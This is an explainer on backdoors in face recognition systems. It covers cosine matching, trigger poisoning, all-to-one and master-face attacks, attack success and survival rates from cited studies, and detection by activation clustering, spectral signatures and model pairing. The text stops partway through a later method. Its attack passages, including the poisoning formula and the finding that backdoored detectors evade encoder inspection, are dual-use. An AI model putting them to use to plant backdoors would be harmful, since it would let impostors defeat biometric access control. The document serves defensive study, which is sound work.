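# Detecting backdoors in face recognition models with embedding analysis and saliency maps

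## How face recognition encoders work and how a backdoor gets into one

A backdoor in a face recognition model is deliberately planted behaviour that appears only when the image contains a particular pattern, object or facial feature, called the trigger. On ordinary photographs, the model recognises people about as well as any other model. When the trigger is present, it mistakes one person for another, so a stranger with the right sticker on one cheek passes as an employee. *Damnatio Memoriae* (2026), a paper on making a model forget chosen people, distinguishes backdoors, which make the system accept a comparison it should reject, from forced forgetting, which makes it reject one it would otherwise accept.

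Detecting a backdoor means finding that behaviour without knowing the trigger, the people involved, or whether the model has a backdoor at all. Inspectors mainly look at the vectors that the model computes from faces and at saliency maps, which are heat maps of how much each part of an image contributed to the model's output.

### From a photograph to a match

A face recognition system runs several programs in sequence. A detector finds the face and marks landmarks such as the eyes, and an alignment step rotates and scales the face so that the eyes land at fixed positions in a small square crop. Many systems add a liveness check, which tries to reject printed photographs and replayed video. A network called the encoder then turns the crop into an embedding, a vector that represents the face. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a study accepted at the 2026 IEEE Conference on Secure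 and Trustworthy Machine Learning, used crops of 112 by 112 pixels and embeddings of 512 numbers, which are typical sizes. Attackers can also plant backdoors in the detector and the liveness check, but the encoder's output determines whom the system recognizes.

No single one of those numbers means anything much. What counts is the direction in which the vector points, and the system compares two faces by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings **a** and **b**:

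cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Some papers use cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity, so a smaller distance means a closer resemblance. When a person enrols, the system stores their embedding. Later it computes a new one from the camera and declares a match if the similarity reaches a threshold. Verification compares the new embedding with one stored embedding, for example to check that a traveller is the passport holder, while identification compares it with every embedding in a gallery. The operator chooses the threshold, and a stricter one rejects more strangers but also more rightful users.

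Encoders learn which faces to treat as similar by training on photographs of many thousands of people, usually with a large-margin loss such as ArcFace. The loss gives each person in the training set a reference direction and penalises the encoder when an embedding of that person's face points away from it. It also adds a margin, which requires each embedding to be closer to its own person's direction than to anyone else's by a clear gap. This packs each person's embeddings together and pushes different people's embeddings apart.

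### What a trigger does to the distances

*Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with photographs of two actors. Bruce Lee is the impostor, who presents the trigger (a checkerboard), and Rowan Atkinson is the victim, the person the model then mistakes him for. The system declares a match when the distance between two embeddings is below 0.25.

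| Distance to a photograph of | Victim | Impostor, no trigger | Impostor with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| the victim | 0.12 | 1.32 | 0.19 |
| the impostor | 1.11 | 0.09 | 0.87 |

Without the checkerboard, Lee's embedding is 1.32 away from Atkinson's, more than five times the threshold, so the system rejects him. Adding the checkerboard reduces the distance to 0.19, which is below the threshold, and the system accepts him as Atkinson.

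The bottom row shows that the same triggered picture is 0.87 away from Lee's own photograph, so the system would no longer recognise him. The checkerboard has moved the picture's embedding away from Lee's and close to the other man's. In a clean model, one without a backdoor, the last two columns would hold similar numbers, because a checkerboard changes little about a face.

A threshold of 0.15 would have rejected this picture and still accepted both genuine pairs, but it offers little protection. Genuine distances spread out with age, pose and lighting, so an operator who tightens the threshold enough to exclude triggered faces will start rejecting customers. An inspector who had the trigger could find out within minutes whether the encoder has a backdoor by putting the trigger on a few faces and measuring the distances, but the inspector doesn't have it.

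Backdoors are one of several ways to fool a face recognition system. In a presentation attack, an attacker holds up a photograph of the victim or wears a mask of the victim's face. In an adversarial attack, an attacker computes a pattern, such as a print for glasses frames, that confuses a model nobody has tampered with. A backdoor attack requires tampering with the model first, but it lets the attacker choose the trigger. The trigger need not resemble the victim, and it may be ordinary enough to pass a liveness check because the face in front of the camera belongs to a live person.

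### Classifiers and encoders

After training, the developer discards the reference directions, because the people at the airport gate are not the people in the training set. The system instead compares embeddings of people who weren't in the training data, which is called open-set recognition. In closed-set recognition, the model is a classifier. It computes a probability for each identity on a list fixed at training time and returns the most probable one.

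Almost every deployed system is open-set, since nobody can list next year's travellers in advance, but much of the research is not. Unnervik's doctoral thesis, *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* (2024), tabulated eight attacks from earlier work by other groups. Five used only classifiers, two were partly open-set, and one compared embeddings throughout. Convenience explains some of this, because in Unnervik's experience classifiers converge substantially faster and with less tweaking. Habit probably explains some more, since the public toolkits for backdoor research mostly re-implement the same general attacks and defences and include little on face recognition.

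The mismatch makes inspection harder. Unnervik and colleagues compared ten earlier detection methods, none of which had been evaluated in an open-set setting. Several of these methods search a model's output classes for one that is suspiciously easy to reach, but a delivered encoder has no output classes.

The mismatch also affects the attacker. *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* (Voth, Dane and colleagues, 2025) found that backdoors designed for classifiers work in basic classification but perform poorly in open-set recognition. The paper introduces a special loss function to make the backdoor effective, which requires the attacker to control the training run as well as the data. That requirement would help protect anyone who trains an encoder in-house on other people's photographs, but attackers no longer need this control.

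### How a poisoned image works

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training set: the attacker alters or relabels some of the images, and ordinary training does the rest. Unnervik and colleagues write the alteration as

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here x is the clean image, p is the pattern, and m is a mask of the same size as the image, with a value from 0 to 1 at each pixel. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel, a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern, and values in between blend the two. For example, with a mask value of 0.3, a pixel of brightness 200 under a pattern of brightness 50 becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 50 = 155.

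The mask sets the trigger's position and strength, and the pattern sets its appearance. A mask that is 1 in a small region and 0 elsewhere gives a patch trigger. One that Le Roux and colleagues used was a square of 15 by 15 random pixels in the corner of the crop, covering less than 2% of its area. A faint mask over the whole face gives a diffuse trigger, such as the sine wave they blended in at 0.3. The formula fits natural triggers less well, because a moustache or a smile changes shape from face to face and so has no fixed mask or pattern. The same formula applies to poisoned images, which go into training, and to triggered images, which someone shows to the finished model.

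Each training image in face recognition is labeled with the person's identity. In a poisoned-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to photographs of other people and labels them as the target. The same face then appears under two identities, and only the trigger distinguishes the two sets of photographs, so training pushes the encoder to rely on it. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to photographs of the target and leaves the labels unchanged. An auditor who checks the labels against the faces will find no errors. Training also pushes the encoder less strongly to rely on the trigger, because the encoder can already place those photographs by the face.

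### One-to-one, all-to-one and master-face backdoors

A one-to-one backdoor works for one chosen impostor. With the checkerboard in the image, the model identifies Lee as Atkinson, but the checkerboard doesn't change how it identifies anyone else. Both men have to be in the training data.

An all-to-one backdoor works for anyone who carries the trigger. In a classifier, the trigger always produces the victim's name. An encoder outputs embeddings instead of names, and the target person in the training set will probably never use the deployed system. Le Roux and colleagues therefore describe an attack in two steps. First, the attacker trains the encoder to map faces with the trigger to a reserved region of the embedding space. Then an insider enrols while wearing the trigger, which stores an embedding in that region, and from then on anyone who wears the trigger matches the insider. The person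 being impersonated is therefore an accomplice, and the attack harms the owner of the system.

A master-face backdoor would not need an accomplice. The encoder would place the triggered face close to many ordinary enrolled people at once, so the attacker could impersonate much of the gallery. This is the most alarming of these designs, but on present evidence it works the least well.

### Routes of entry

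Unnervik describes how a face recognition model is typically made. One institution crawls the web for faces and labels them automatically. A second downloads the collection, trains a model and publishes it. A third downloads the model, runs some performance tests and deploys it. At least three parties are therefore involved, not counting file hosts, and the institution that deploys the model usually has no way to check the others.

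What an attacker can do depends on their role in building or distributing the model. A supplier of bought or donated data can alter images and labels but can't control the training. A company that rents out computing power, or trains the model on contract, can also change the training procedure. Whoever publishes or hosts the finished weights can do all of this or replace the weights file with another. Further training by the customer doesn't necessarily remove the danger, and Unnervik and colleagues count fine-tuned downloads among the risks, along with a malicious member of the development team. The route also affects what evidence is left, because a customer who buys only finished weights doesn't have the poisoned images that a buyer of poisoned data would still hold.

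Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, argue that having to manipulate the training data makes backdoor attacks much harder and so limits them in practice. This is a fair argument about outsiders who must break into a company's private collection, but it applies less to someone who publishes their own poisoned model for others to download. Poisoning the training data may also be easier than it looks. *Wicked Oddities* examines clean-label attackers who supply images for the target class alone and know nothing about the model or the other classes, with face recognition as its example. In experiments on several benchmark datasets, carefully selecting which images to poison made these attacks more effective.

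### How well the attacks work on encoders

Le Roux and colleagues tested whether poisoned data alone, with an unmodified large-margin loss, could put an all-to-one backdoor into an encoder. For each of five architectures, they trained a clean encoder and then continued training it on a set that contained triggered faces relabelled to one identity.

Attack success rate normally means the share of triggered images that produce the false identity the attacker wanted. For an open-set all-to-one backdoor it has to be a share of pairs: two different people, both with the trigger, whom the encoder matches. With relabelled data it came out at or near 100% on all five architectures, for the patch and for the sine wave, across seven test collections. (How few poisoned images suffice is a separate matter, but the number is small.) Their results on clean faces, for the patch trigger, look like this:

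| Encoder | Genuine pairs rejected, clean model | Genuine pairs rejected, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| GhostFaceNet | 30.7% | 26.3% |
| IRSE50 | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| MobileFaceNet | 15.3% | 20.1% |
| ResNet50 | 10.6% | 11.0% |
| RobFaceNet | 24.2% | 25.8% |

These are the rejections at a strict threshold that allows one false match in 10,000 comparisons of clean faces. Two of the backdoored encoders did slightly better than their clean versions, perhaps because of the extra training. MobileFaceNet did somewhat worse, but the gap between its backdoored and clean versions shrank to about one percentage point at a threshold ten times more lenient.

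Results with clean labels were much more uneven. On the four architectures where training converged, the small patch never exceeded 7.3%. The sine wave ranged from 6% to 84% depending on the encoder and test collection. A larger mask-like pattern, tested only on MobileFaceNet, reached 100%.

Master-face attacks, where only one of the two faces carries the trigger, had success rates of at most 15.2%. Even that may overstate their effectiveness, since the highest rates came from the encoders that had trained worst. But when the group put the trigger on both faces, the relabelled master-face encoders matched between 95.5% and 100% of the pairs, so testing with the trigger on only one face would have made these encoders look nearly harmless.

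One-to-one backdoors are harder to plant, at least with a small trigger. Unnervik and colleagues trained many copies of FaceNet, an older and much-studied encoder, and reached an average success rate of 98.7% with a large checkerboard but only 39.4% with a small square. Results with the small square varied widely, and most runs fell short of the group's own threshold for a working backdoor. Accuracy on clean faces fell from around 86% to 84.4%.

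### Why an accuracy test misses it

An accuracy test usually misses a backdoor because the backdoor affects only images containing the trigger, and an ordinary test collection has none unless the trigger is something as common as glasses. Adding more clean faces only gives a more precise measure of accuracy on clean images, which the attacker left unchanged. A one-to-one backdoor is even harder to detect this way, since the test would need an image of the right person with the right trigger, and FaceNet's training set in these experiments had over 10,000 people.

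A customer has no clean version of the delivered model to compare it with, so small losses, such as the point or two that FaceNet lost or MobileFaceNet's extra rejections, would be hard to notice. MobileFaceNet's 20.1% rejection rate is high only compared with the 15.3% of its clean version, since the clean encoders in the same experiment range from 8.2% to 30.7%.

Clumsy attacks can be easier to detect. Unnervik and colleagues found networks with high overall accuracy and a high attack success rate that no longer recognized the impostor or the victim without the trigger. They discarded these as failed backdoors. Average accuracy over thousands of people would hide this damage. Accuracy broken down by person might reveal it, but only for people in the training set and only if the attacker was careless.

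### Whether it has happened

As of 2024, Unnervik knew of no case in the wild of a backdoor hidden in a model's weights. The closest case was a security firm's discovery of around a hundred models carrying malicious code on Hugging Face, the large public repository. That code runs on the user's computer when the file loads, and ordinary software analysis can find it, whereas a backdoor in the weights involves no code. Some of the uploads may also have been researchers' own experiments. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none because, as Unnervik and colleagues point out, without thorough detection techniques one can only speculate about whether anyone has planted such a backdoor.

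The existing examples of these backdoors are demonstrations by researchers. Le Roux and colleagues trained an encoder to respond to a beige sticky note, then used an ordinary webcam to photograph ten people holding one. The whole system falsely matched about 70% of the pairs when both pictures were from the same day, and around 20% when they were from different days.

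## Choosing what to test and which traces to expect

An inspector may want to know whether someone poisoned a training set, whether a finished model has a backdoor, or whether the face now at the camera is activating one. The inspector's access determines which of these they can check. A company that trains its own encoder has the training images and can search them. A customer who downloads weights has only the model. The operator of an airport gate may have only the arriving faces and the embeddings that a supplier's server returns for them.

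Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the other two. Poisoned data doesn't always produce a backdoored model. Unnervik and colleagues poisoned the training data of every FaceNet meant to learn their small-square trigger, but only six of those networks met the group's standard for a working backdoor. A company can also search its images, find nothing, and then install a backdoored model because someone replaced the weights file. And a backdoored model may process ordinary faces for years before anyone shows it the trigger. During that time, a monitor that checks arriving faces would correctly raise no alarm.

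*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) covers both detecting a backdoor and identifying its trigger, for natural triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat. On a compromised network, the true trigger was among the method's top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple brute-force search.

### What each kind of test needs

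Unnervik and colleagues sorted ten earlier detection methods and their own, model pairing, by the access each requires. Model pairing runs two encoders on the same face and treats disagreement between them as a warning. One of the earlier methods, from the same institute, is described in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (Unnervik and Marcel, 2022). It compares a suspect model's weights with those of clean models trained on the same data. The table groups all eleven methods by how they work.

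| Kind of test | Question | Images needed | Weights needed | Other models needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping training images by the activity they cause inside the model (Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering) | Is the training set poisoned? | The whole training set | Yes | None |
| Trigger search (Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE) | Is the model backdoored? | Some clean images | Yes | None |
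| Trigger search without real images (DeepInspect) | Is the model backdoored? | None | Yes | None |
| Comparing weights with those of clean models (Unnervik and Marcel) | Is the model backdoored? | The clean part of the training set | Yes | Several clean ones |
| A second network trained to tell clean models from backdoored ones (MNTD) | Is the model backdoored? | Some clean images | No | Clean ones |
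| Checking internal activity or the most influential image region (NIC, SentiNet) | Is this face activating a backdoor? | Some clean images | Yes | None |
| Blending other pictures over the incoming one (STRIP) | Is this face activating a backdoor? | Some clean images | No | None |
| Model pairing (Unnervik and colleagues) | Is this face activating a backdoor? | Some clean images | No | A second encoder, not necessarily clean |

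Tests that don't need the model's weights can work through a supplier's server only if the server returns enough information. Model pairing needs the embeddings, so it won't work with a service that returns only "match" or "no match".

Clean reference models are probably the hardest requirement to meet. Unnervik and Marcel used 18, all with the same architecture as the suspect model and fine-tuned on the clean data. A customer who can produce 18 trustworthy models could simply deploy one of them, so the test makes most sense for auditing a supplier. A company that runs the training itself can also monitor how early the encoder learns each identity, since it tends to learn a poisoned one unusually early.

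Having the right access doesn't mean that the method will work on an encoder, since only the evaluation of model pairing used one.

### Which network to test

Le Roux and colleagues backdoored one network at a time (the detector, the liveness check or the encoder) and measured how often the attack succeeded against the whole system. They tried 20 combinations of two detectors, two liveness checks and five encoders on 4,096 pictures of 256 people. An attack counted as successful when the system matched two different people carrying the same trigger.

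One of the most successful attacks used a backdoored detector. When a sine wave covers the face, the detector still finds it but reports landmarks as if the head were tilted by 30 degrees. The average distance between its landmarks and those of an independent detector rose from 14.7 on clean faces to 125.7 on triggered ones. The alignment step relies on those landmarks, so it leaves the face crooked in the crop. The clean liveness check passed 97.6% of these crops. The clean encoder, trained on upright faces, then gave different people such similar embeddings that 98.3% of the pairs matched. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that crooked crops disrupt the later networks because these networks rely on the parts of a face being in their usual places.

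They combine the three stages into a survival rate:

survival rate = D × L × E

D is the detector's average precision on triggered faces, roughly the share it finds. L is the share of those faces that the liveness check passes. E is the share of pairs of different people that the encoder matches among the remaining faces. For the crooked-landmark attack, D × L × E = 0.974 × 0.976 × 0.983 = 93.4%.

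The first two factors are measured on single faces and the third on pairs, so the product best describes an attacker at the gate whose accomplice has already enrolled. If the accomplice also had to enrol successfully at the first attempt, and the two attempts were independent, the figure would be about 89%.

The next table gives results for one of the 20 systems, with the backdoor in different places.

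| Backdoored network | Trigger | D | L | E | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, which reports false landmarks | Sine wave | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Detector, which reports a face where there is only a pattern | Sine wave | 99.9% | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% |
| Liveness check | Sine wave | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Encoder | Sine wave | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
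| Encoder | Small patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |

The encoder is clean in the first three rows, so inspecting it, however thoroughly, would have found nothing. Replacing it would hardly have helped either. With the same backdoored detector and liveness check, survival rates ranged from 82.9% to 93.9% across the five clean encoders.

The choice of liveness check mattered far more. When Le Roux and colleagues swapped in the other check, it passed only 1.6% of the crooked crops, and the survival rate fell from 93.4% to 0.9%. But with the same swap, the survival rate was still 73.5% for the detector that reports a nonexistent face.

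One figure in these results looks mislabelled. The first liveness check, while clean, is reported to have rejected 96.0% of clean live faces. If so, the attack rates measured with it would mean little. But when tested alone, the same network had an equal error rate of 2.8%, meaning that at one setting it wrongly accepted 2.8% of fake faces and wrongly rejected 2.8% of live ones. So 96.0% is more likely the share of live faces that it accepted.

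The crooked-landmark attack was also less reliable with a physical trigger. When the group printed the trigger on paper and held it up to a camera, the landmarks flickered between the right and wrong positions, and the group did not compute a survival rate. The nonexistent-face attack worked reliably with a printed trigger, with a survival rate above 95%.

An inspector should test every network that came from outside. For the detector, an operator could start by running an independent detector alongside the installed one and logging large disagreements about landmarks, or faces that only one of the two finds. Le Roux and colleagues used an independent detector only to measure their attack. They did not try this as a defence, and it would work only while someone was showing the trigger.

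The liveness-check row also shows that an inspector could easily mistake a clean encoder for a backdoored one. The clean encoder in that row received normally aligned faces, yet it matched 89.6% of the pairs that carried the sine wave. With the RobFaceNet architecture, the clean encoder matched 95.5% and the backdoored one 95.7%, although the comparison is rough because the clean encoders received printed or replayed faces and the backdoored ones received live faces. A strong pattern over the whole face evidently makes some clean encoders match different people. Small patches don't have this effect. The clean encoder in the table matched 2.9% of pairs with a patch, close to its ordinary error rate, while the backdoored version matched 97.8%. An inspector therefore has to try the same pattern on a clean encoder before treating a match between two triggered faces as evidence of a backdoor.

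### Traces in a backdoored encoder

The most direct trace is that the embedding of a triggered face moves from the wearer's own cluster to the victim's or, in an all-to-one backdoor, to the reserved region, because training pulled the relabelled images there. This shift is large enough to measure easily, but only on an image that contains the trigger. Such images exist in a poisoned training set and appear at the camera during an attack, but a customer with a weights file and a folder of clean photographs has none. A second encoder helps at the camera because, unless it has the same backdoor, it places the triggered face near the wearer's other photographs, so the two encoders give conflicting results.

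The embeddings of the impostor's clean photographs can also shift. With a small trigger, the impostor's clean and triggered photographs are almost identical, yet the encoder has to map them to distant embeddings. Training may end up displacing both. An inspector can look for this shift without the trigger, but has to find the right person among thousands. Accuracy is a poor guide because a displaced embedding still counts as correct if it is closer to its own person's direction than to anyone else's. In the experiments of Unnervik and colleagues, networks trained with the small trigger still recognised the clean impostor 90.8% of the time on average and the victim 83.5%, while accuracy over everyone was 84.4%. The victim's figure varied by about 15 percentage points from one network to another.

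A patch trigger should also make one small region of the image dominate the output. Only the trigger distinguishes the relabelled images, so the encoder has to give its few pixels more weight than the rest of the face. Saliency maps can show this imbalance. A related sign is that changing the rest of the image doesn't change the output. Diffuse triggers have no such region, and a natural trigger such as glasses covers a part of the face that a clean encoder uses anyway.

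A backdoor barely changes accuracy on clean faces, because the model is still trained on the unaltered photographs. Unnervik and colleagues measured how well a backdoored FaceNet and a clean one each agreed with another encoder on clean faces, and the scores were virtually identical.

### Two t-SNE plots and how far to trust them

Researchers often show these displacements with t-SNE, which plots points from a space of hundreds of dimensions in two dimensions, keeping neighbours together where possible. Unnervik and colleagues published two of these plots, one for a fairly effective backdoor and one for a weak one. Each face appears twice, embedded once by a backdoored FaceNet and once by InsightFace, an unmodified off-the-shelf encoder. They first translated FaceNet's embeddings into InsightFace's space to make the two comparable.

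In the plot of the effective backdoor, the two encoders' embeddings match for the victim and for uninvolved people, whose points form one cluster per person. For the triggered impostor, FaceNet's points have moved towards the victim's cluster, but InsightFace's have not. The gap between the encoders is smaller for the impostor's clean photographs. Unnervik and colleagues interpret that smaller gap as damage, because a clean photograph of the impostor should not activate the backdoor.

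In the plot of the weak backdoor, the victim's points don't form a cluster, and the triggered impostor lies farther from them instead of closer. A detection method may well miss a network like this, but Unnervik and colleagues point out that it has little backdoor behaviour to detect. They had selected their networks by how well they classified people from the training set, and then used the embeddings. Success at classification apparently doesn't guarantee a backdoor that works in the embeddings.

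Both plots depend on colours that mark the impostor, the victim and the triggered pictures. An inspector wouldn't know which dots to colour, so the plots are better for illustrating the traces than for finding them.

The drawing method adds problems of its own. For each point i, t-SNE computes how strongly every other point j counts as its neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

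Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j in the original space, and the sum runs over all points k other than i. The program chooses a width σᵢ for each point so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. It then computes corresponding values for the points on the page using a different curve and moves these points until the two sets of values match as closely as possible.

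Because the widths adapt, t-SNE expands dense clusters and shrinks sparse ones. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) plotted two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and they came out about the same size. Distances between clusters may also mean nothing. With three clusters of 50 points each, a perplexity of 50 showed fairly well which two were closer together, but with 200 points per cluster, no perplexity they tried showed this. At a perplexity of 2, 500 points of random noise seemed to form dramatic clusters.

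In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved that data with arbitrarily weak clusters can produce any well-clustered plot. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction in t-SNE's formula by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels, so the plot doesn't change. Suppose that squared distances are 1 within clusters and 9 between them, so that points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same one. Adding 100 makes the squared distances 101 and 109, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.44. The clusters have almost disappeared, but t-SNE draws the same plot. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with a real dataset of 2,638 cells by constructing a weakly clustered dataset that has the same plot.

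This matters for face recognition because a match depends on the absolute distance. For embeddings scaled to length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so adding a constant to every squared distance lowers every similarity by an equal amount. In principle, then, two encoders could produce the same plot even if triggered faces fall within the matching threshold for one and outside it for the other.

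A plot can also hide a real difference. Bergam and colleagues found that far outliers often end up inside the clusters of ordinary points, so a few faces in a reserved region could be hard to spot. Unnervik and Marcel saw a milder case when they plotted the weights of clean and backdoored networks. The backdoored ones seemed to separate only at the edges of the clusters. Yet when they ran their numerical test on 22 backdoored networks and 12 clean ones not used as references, every backdoored network got a more anomalous score than every clean one. They concluded that the plot probably understated the difference.

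An inspector can still use t-SNE to choose which faces to examine, preferably after drawing several plots with different perplexities. The next step is to measure the distances between those faces in the original space, as in the table for Lee and Atkinson.

### Searching the enrolled gallery

An all-to-one attack needs an accomplice who enrols with the trigger, because ordinary people's embeddings don't lie in the reserved region. That enrolment leaves evidence in the gallery, a database the operator controls even if the encoder runs on someone else's server. The attacks through a backdoored detector or liveness check also relied on an accomplice, so searching the gallery might expose attacks that inspecting the encoder could not.

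The accomplice's embedding probably wouldn't stand out by its position. Large-margin training keeps each person's embeddings apart from everyone else's, so a single embedding in the reserved region looks about as isolated as any other. Two accomplices with the same trigger would match each other, and a routine search for duplicate enrollments would find them.

To find a single accomplice, the operator could take new photographs of enrolled people without glasses, stickers or make-up. In the earlier example, the distance between Lee's triggered and ordinary pictures was 0.87, more than three times the threshold, so an accomplice who enrolled with the trigger should also fail to match their own record. However, the clean encoder in the system described above also rejected 3.7% of genuine pairs. In a gallery of 10,000, the operator would have to call back about 370 innocent people to find one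 accomplice, and call them back again if they failed a second time.

Nobody appears to have tested any of this. Le Roux and colleagues leave detecting poisoned enrolled embeddings to future work, and none of the eleven methods in the access table searches a gallery.

Even a confirmed find would not prove that a model has a backdoor, because the attack by Chen, Shen and colleagues works on a clean encoder. The accomplice enrols in a specially computed mask that gives different wearers similar embeddings. When Le Roux and colleagues rebuilt the attack, the clean encoder in their example system matched 97.1% of the masked pairs that reached it, although the liveness check stopped most masked faces and the survival rate was 23.6%. The search can also miss a real backdoor, because in a one-to-one attack the victim enrols normally and the stored embedding is genuine.

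## Searching the training images for a poisoned identity

A company that trains its own encoder still has the training images, including any that an attacker poisoned, each filed under a person's name. Checking them all by eye is rarely practical. MegaFace, the face dataset that Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) used in *Demon in the Variant*, has about 4 million training images of 647,608 people. Most methods therefore use the encoder to narrow the search. The company trains on the suspect images, runs all of them through the finished encoder, and checks whether the embeddings under each label form one group or two.

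The images under a poisoned label should form two groups, because the encoder places the victim's genuine photographs by the face and the relabelled photographs of other people by the trigger. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, add that a relabelled picture still looks mostly like the person in it. The network must still distinguish that person from the victim when the trigger is absent, so the trigger tends to move the picture only part of the way from that person's photographs towards the victim's. Training gives the network no similar reason to separate two photographs of the same person. Latent separability is the assumption that poisoned and clean images form separate groups inside the network.

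### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues take the output of the network's last hidden layer for every training image. In a face encoder this output is the embedding, because the next layer consists of the reference directions. They group these vectors by label and compress each one to 10 numbers, because distances become less informative in hundreds of dimensions. Then they run k-means with two clusters on each label's vectors. K-means places two centres, assigns every point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

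K-means returns two clusters whether or not anything is wrong, so the inspector needs a way to judge them. Chen and colleagues tried three:

- **Relative size.** The poisoned images nearly always ended up in a cluster of their own, so a label with 15% poisoned images split 85 to 15. Clean labels usually split more evenly, but some split 70 to 30.
- **Silhouette score.** For each point, let *a* be its average distance to its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the other. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), averaged over all points, and a high value means a clear gap. Clean labels scored at most 0.11. Most poisoned ones scored 0.15 or more, but two of the ten scored only 0.10 and 0.09.
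- **Reclassification.** The inspector retrains the network without the suspect cluster and has the new network classify the removed images. Genuine images mostly get their old label back, and relabelled ones mostly get the label of their real class. This worked best and separated every poisoned label from every clean one, but it requires another training run.

The clustering sorted 99.97% of images correctly in a dataset of handwritten digits with 10% of each label poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, so the separation comes from what the network has learned. Chen and colleagues also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one label to see whether k-means would divide it by digit. K-means still separated the poisoned images from the clean ones, with 99.9% accuracy.

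These were classifiers with a few classes. The gap could be narrower in a face encoder, because large-margin training pulls every image with a given label towards the same direction, whether or not the label is correct. Clean labels can also look suspicious. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many sets of clean images had higher silhouette scores than sets that included triggered ones. That study took its triggers from a search of the models for patterns that behave like backdoors, so poor separation is less surprising there. High scores on clean images are still false alarms, whatever the trigger.

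### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each image instead of dividing a label into clusters. For each label, their procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the average embedding and subtract it from every embedding.
2. Find the direction **v** in which the centred embeddings spread out most, which mathematicians call the top singular vector.
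3. Score each image by its squared projection onto that direction.
4. Remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the inspector thinks an attacker could have poisoned, and retrain.

If **r** is an image's embedding and **m** is the average for its label, then

score = ((**r** − **m**) · **v**)²

When a small group of points lies far from all the others, the line connecting the two groups tends to be the direction of greatest spread, so the small group gets the highest scores.

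Suppose one label has seven genuine images, A to G, and two poisoned ones, P and Q, and each embedding has two numbers instead of 512. In the second version of the example, F and G are photographs of the same person as a child, which changes only the second number in their embeddings.

| Image | Embedding | Score | Embedding, with F and G as a child | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 5) | 4 | (1, 5) | 1 |
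| B | (2, 6) | 1 | (2, 6) | 0 |
| C | (2, 4) | 1 | (2, 4) | 4 |
| D | (2, 7) | 1 | (2, 7) | 1 |
| E | (2, 3) | 1 | (2, 3) | 9 |
| F | (3, 4) | 0 | (3, 9) | 9 |
| G | (3, 6) | 0 | (3, 10) | 16 |
| P (poisoned) | (6, 6) | 9 | (6, 6) | 0 |
| Q (poisoned) | (6, 4) | 9 | (6, 4) | 4 |

In the first version, the average is (3, 5). The squared deviations from it add up to 26 for the first number and 14 for the second, and the two numbers are uncorrelated, so **v** points along the first number. P's score is (6 − 3)² = 9. An inspector who expects two poisoned images removes three: P, Q and the clean image A.

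With the childhood photographs, the average is (3, 6) and the sums are 26 and 44. Now **v** points along the second number, which reflects age. The inspector removes E, F and G, which are all genuine, and leaves both poisoned images in the training set.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes of 5,000 each. They usually removed all or nearly all of the 250 or 500 poisoned images. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but after retraining the trigger worked only 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% in a clean network. The method has a high false alarm rate. The inspector doesn't know which label is poisoned, so the procedure removes images from every class. With 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 from each class, so it discards at least 3,500 (7%) of the 50,000 clean images.

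Variation within a label did not always defeat the method. When the group merged cats and dogs into one class called "pets", it still removed every poisoned car from that class. What matters is how far apart the poisoned and clean images are compared with the ordinary spread. Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if

(distance between the two group averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where ε is the poisoned share of the label and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. With 5% poisoned, the averages have to be about 11σ apart, and with 20% about 5.5σ. The method can succeed with less, but the formula shows why a few poisoned images are harder to find than many.

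The proof also requires a large number of images, proportional to d log(n) / ε, where n is the number of images, d is the embedding dimension, and ε is the fraction of images poisoned. With 512-dimensional embeddings and 5% of the images poisoned, d / ε alone is 10,240, so the guarantee does not apply to a person with six photographs.

### Identity plus variation

Tang and colleagues reduce the problem of the childhood photographs by measuring how much photographs of one person normally differ. They treat each embedding as a sum:

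**r** = **μ** + **e**

Here **μ** is the identity, which is the same in all photographs of a person, and **e** is the variation due to pose, lighting, expression and so on. They assume that the variation follows the same distribution for everyone, so that a smile, for example, shifts the embedding in much the same way whoever is smiling. The test then works as follows:

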